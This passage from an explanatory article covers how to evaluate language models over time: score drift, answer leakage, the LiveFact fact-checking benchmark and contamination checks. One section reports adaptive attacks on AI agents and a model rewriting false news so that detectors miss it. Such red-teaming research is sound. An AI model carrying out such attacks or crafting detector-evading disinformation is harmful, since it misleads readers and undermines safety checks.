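With ten years of data, the latest score is a better guide than the pooled scores when $b$ is more than about 18% of $\sigma$. Below that, pooling is better because a single year's score is noisy.

In October 2026, Thomas and colleagues tested which case is more common. They ran 13 open models on 12 dated datasets covering subjects such as biomedicine, patents, court citations and software vulnerabilities. They also ran six of the models with reasoning switched on. They then predicted each period's score from the earlier ones. The table shows the average error in points on a 100-point scale.

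| Prediction method | Next year's score | Next month's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2, a general forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using the latest score instead of the average cut the error by about a third for years and a fifth for months. Exponential smoothing is a compromise between the two. It updates a running forecast $f$ with each new score $y$:

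$$f_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha) f_t.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the latest score gets 30% of the weight, the one before it 21%, and so on. Smoothing helped more with monthly scores than with yearly ones, probably because a single month has fewer questions.

The gain is only about one point, but pooling can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In one dataset, models assign scientific papers to subject categories. Llama 3.1 70B ranked first on the pooled average in all 11 years tested, although Qwen3 32B with reasoning was the best model in ten of them. Llama had led on the older papers, which still dominated the average. This was the worst such case that Thomas and colleagues found. Across all the datasets, methods that took account of dates roughly halved the share of yearly choices in which the chosen model scored more than two points below the best one.

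The latest month alone was a poor basis for choosing a model. It predicted scores better than the pooled average did but picked the best model less often. Much of its advantage came from predicting changes common to all the models, such as a month of harder questions, and these don't affect which model is best. After Thomas and colleagues removed the part of the error that all models shared, the latest month's advantage over the average fell from 20% to 3%, while Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23%. It is therefore safer to compare models over several recent months.

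Subtracting a standard amount for each year won't correct an old score, because scores can also rise, as GPT-5.6's did on later news. Those news questions all came from articles published by 2020, so the model's knowledge cutoff doesn't explain the rise.

### Answers that leak into the test

Old questions can also be contaminated, because a model may have seen the answers in training or may find them through search. Dammu (2026), in *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, looked for items from five question-answering benchmarks in C4, a large public collection of web text, and in the first three pages of live search results. Depending on the benchmark, C4 contained both the question and the answer for 2.6–5.0% of items, and the search results contained both for 1.5–9.2%. The matching pages ranked in the top ten on average, so a model with a search tool could well read them.

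Dammu treats these rates as lower bounds because the method misses paraphrases. But the method may also count legitimate evidence as contamination. One example is an encyclopaedia article on the Anglo-Zanzibar War, which matched a question about the shortest war in history. A search tool ought to find that article, whereas finding a copy of the benchmark's answer list would be contamination.

The usual check for contamination compares a model's scores on material from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions. Models legitimately know more about the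 period close to their cutoff, which produces the same pattern as leaked answers.

Even a partial leak can raise a forecasting score a lot. Let $H$ be the probability an honest model would give, $Y$ the outcome (1 or 0), and $w$ how far leaked information moves the forecast towards the outcome. The squared error is then

$$\big((1-w)H + wY - Y\big)^2 = (1-w)^2(H-Y)^2.$$

If a forecast made without leaked information gives a 40% chance to an event that then happens, its squared error is 0.36. A leak that raises the forecast to 70%, halfway to certainty, lowers the error to 0.09. This reduction is three quarters of what knowing the outcome would give.

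Measuring leakage requires a baseline, and Zhang and Stadie suggest an older model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's average error is 0.06 higher on questions from after its cutoff than on earlier ones, and the older model's error rises by 0.04 across the same questions. The estimated effect of leakage is the difference, 0.02. This assumes that both models' performance would change equally without leakage, but a weak older model may know too little for its performance to decline. Zhang and Stadie also looked for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, which would suggest leakage. Among leading models, they found one such jump, and no significant leakage in five models that had scored higher on the older material.

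*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) estimates how much of the reasoning behind a prediction relies on facts from after the date the model was supposed to be predicting from. But methods that detect past contamination can't guarantee that a benchmark will stay clean, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out. The alternative is to keep writing new questions.

New test questions can still be easy to answer without the knowledge they are meant to test. *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (Chen, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) tested detectors based on models such as GPT-4o on claims from two fact-checking websites. Without search, accuracy on Snopes fell for claims from after the models' cutoffs, as expected, but accuracy on PolitiFact kept rising. Recent false claims on PolitiFact were more sensational, so models could recognise many of them without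 knowing the facts. Search created another problem, because the detectors could find and copy the fact-checker's published verdict.

### LiveFact

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in April 2026, adds new events each month and limits the evidence by date. The first edition covers 737 events from the "World" section of Google News in November 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims about them, split roughly equally among real, fake and ambiguous, and the researchers reviewed each claim. An ambiguous claim typically attaches an unverifiable motive or detail to a real event.

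For each claim, a model receives a short background note and the headlines, sources and dates of related web pages. It sees only pages published up to one of three cutoffs: three days before the event made headlines, the day itself, or three days after. It then labels the claim as real, fake or ambiguous.

LiveFact scores these labels in two ways. Classification mode compares them with the claim's final status. Inference mode compares them with what a careful reader could conclude from the evidence available at the time, so the right label can change as evidence arrives:

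| Evidence up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| The day itself | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

This is a real improvement on benchmarks with one fixed label, because it gives credit for recognising that nobody could know the answer yet. But the early labels are so unbalanced that a program which always answers "ambiguous" would be right 84% of the time. None of the models did better:

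| Model | Final status, three days before | Final status, three days after | Inference mode, three days before | Macro-F1, inference mode, three days before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52% | 82% | 67% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 77% | 81% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 72% | 83% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 50% | 79% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 70% | 24% | 0.34 |
| Always "ambiguous" | 34% | 34% | 84% | 0.30 |

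Xu and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The program that always answers "ambiguous" has an F1 score of $2(0.842)(1)/(0.842+1) = 0.91$ for that label and zero for the other two, so its macro-F1 is about 0.30.

They also subtract each model's early accuracy in classification mode from its early accuracy in inference mode, and treat a large gap as a sign that the model recognises uncertainty. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest gap, at 38 points. The program that always answers "ambiguous" would have a gap of 51 points, so this measure can't distinguish recognising uncertainty from a tendency to abstain.

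The overall score has the opposite problem, because it includes early accuracy in classification mode, which rewards guessing. A model that judged the early evidence perfectly would call 3,698 claims ambiguous, but many of these later proved real or fake, so it would match the final status of only about 49% of all claims. GPT-OSS-120B matched 56%. Its training ended long before November 2025, so it can't have remembered the events. Its extra correct answers must have come from hints in the early headlines or in the claims themselves, for example if o4-mini's false claims sounded less plausible than its true ones. Running the models without any headlines, as researchers did to expose the shortcuts in FEVER, would show how often they can guess the final status from the claims alone.

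The line between fake and ambiguous claims is also uncertain. When three Chinese astronauts were stranded in orbit, one claim cited a leaked bulletin saying they had used over 65% of their emergency oxygen. Another said China had delayed a docking by 45 minutes to suit television schedules. The first is labelled fake and the second ambiguous, but headlines probably wouldn't show whether either was true. On the day itself, GPT-5.2 called 147 of the 1,390 fake claims ambiguous and only three real. Xu and colleagues consider the 147 answers too cautious, but some may have been reasonable.

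In a second edition, with 4,222 claims from December 2025, seven of the eight models tested scored within three points of their November accuracy when given evidence up to three days after the event. The eighth, DeepSeek-V3.1, rose from 64% to 74% and overtook Qwen3-32B, which had been eight points ahead. The cause may be technical, such as answers that the scoring program could not read in the first run, but the November results alone would have misled anyone choosing between the two models.

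### Replacing the names

Xu and colleagues also check whether a model has memorised the test. They replace the names in each claim and its evidence with invented ones, so that "Trump" might become "Wannetta", and run the model again. They then multiply the fall in accuracy by the share of answers that changed:

$$\text{contamination factor} = (\text{fall in accuracy}) \times (\text{share of answers changed}) \times 100.$$

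If accuracy falls by 4 percentage points and 15% of the answers change, the factor is $0.04 \times 0.15 \times 100 = 0.6$. The factor has no natural threshold, so we have to compare it with the factor of a model known to be clean.

To obtain such a comparison, they deliberately trained three models on LiveFact's claims and answers. The factor for one of them, Qwen3-30B, rose from 0.08 to 5.18. The clean model's 0.08 is probably too low, because it assumes that only 1.5% of the answers changed. The model's accuracy changed by 7.9 points on average across the six sets of scores, so at least 7.9% of the answers must have changed. Using 7.9% gives a factor of about 0.4, still far below 5.18.

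Replacing the names revealed only part of the inflation. With evidence up to three days after the event, training on the answers raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on the original claims by 23 points, from 77% to 100%. On the renamed claims, the model trained on the answers was still 13 points more accurate than the clean model. It had evidently learned something besides the names, perhaps the rest of the wording or the style that goes with each label. The simulation was also extreme, since test answers made up 30% of the fine-tuning data. A few copies among trillions of words might have too small an effect for this method to detect.

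### Attackers who learn from replies

A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated, as a fixed set of questions does, because developers can train models against it. Such a test also tries each attack only once, whereas a real attacker can read the model's reply and try something else.

Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), used language models to attack AI agents in 21 simulated tasks. Attacks succeeded in 0–1% of cases when only the first attempt counted, and in 8–19% when the attacker had 15 rounds and could see the earlier replies. Some of this increase may come from the extra attempts rather than from learning. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed in $1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 14\%$ of cases. Isolating the effect of learning would also require testing an attacker that gets 15 tries but never sees a reply. For someone deciding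 whether to deploy a model, the total risk matters more than its cause.

Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence that feedback helps attackers. In their study covering PolitiFact and Snopes, they also had a model revise false news stories using a detector's explanations of its verdicts. The revised stories were harder to detect than the first drafts, even for detectors that had not supplied feedback. People with access to Google still judged 99 of 100 examples correctly.

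One attacker's failure is weak evidence that a model is safe. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. Averages can also hide weaknesses on particular tasks. Attacks succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 overall, but on one task they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% of the time against GPT.

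### A test one could run

Suppose a news organisation wants to choose a model to answer readers' questions in several languages. Each month, its staff write new questions in every language from local reporting. For each question, they record the date of the event, the date for which the answer is correct, and a page that supports the answer. The Japanese benchmark in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) ties every label to a stated time in this way, and only some of the models tested took account of that time when the question included it.

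Some questions should be about facts that have changed since the models' cutoffs, and others about facts that could have changed but have not. Otherwise, a model could do well by assuming that everything has changed. The staff then give all candidate models the same questions in the same week. This avoids a problem in InfoOps Bench, where newer models faced different claims from older ones. The staff report results separately for material from before the cutoff, after it and from the latest month, and use a smoothed average of recent months to choose a model.

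Testers should run each model without search, with live search, and with a saved set of pages. Live search is closest to real use, but its results change from day to day. Saved pages let others repeat the test later and see whether the model failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. Dammu likewise recommends keeping the retrieved evidence with each question. Testers should exclude pages that reproduce the test but keep ordinary sources.

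To test how the models handle corrections, the staff pair each false correction with a valid one of similar length, tone and source type. A model passes a pair only if it rejects the false correction and accepts the valid one. A model that always accepts or always rejects corrections therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random would pass a quarter of the pairs on average.

Tests should score abstention separately. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 75 right, while another answers 70 and gets 63 right. The first has higher accuracy but gives 25 wrong answers, compared with seven for the second. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so the results should list right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They should also separate questions that the available evidence can settle from those it can't. A model that always abstains would then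 score 100% on the second group and zero on the first, instead of the single score of 84% it would get on LiveFact's early claims.

Testers should run attacks separately from ordinary questions, because averaging the two would hide both results. Several attackers, including people, should get a fixed number of tries and see only what a real user would see. Testers should report the success rate after one try, after five and after all of them. They should also try the attackers on cases where a successful attack is already known, to learn how many weaknesses the attackers usually miss.

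Finally, the staff report every result by language and by subject, and name the group where the model does worst. *CommunityFact* (2026), a multilingual benchmark built from the notes that users of X attach to misleading posts, requires this because overall scores hid large differences. If 90% of the questions are in English and a model gets 96% of those right but only 70% of the rest, its overall score is still 93%.

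A model can score low on a small group of questions by chance. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 85%, a score has a standard error of about 3.6 points. If the model had that same true accuracy on six groups of that size, its lowest score would still be about 80.5% on average. The staff should test the apparent worst group again on the next month's questions before concluding that the model is less accurate on it.
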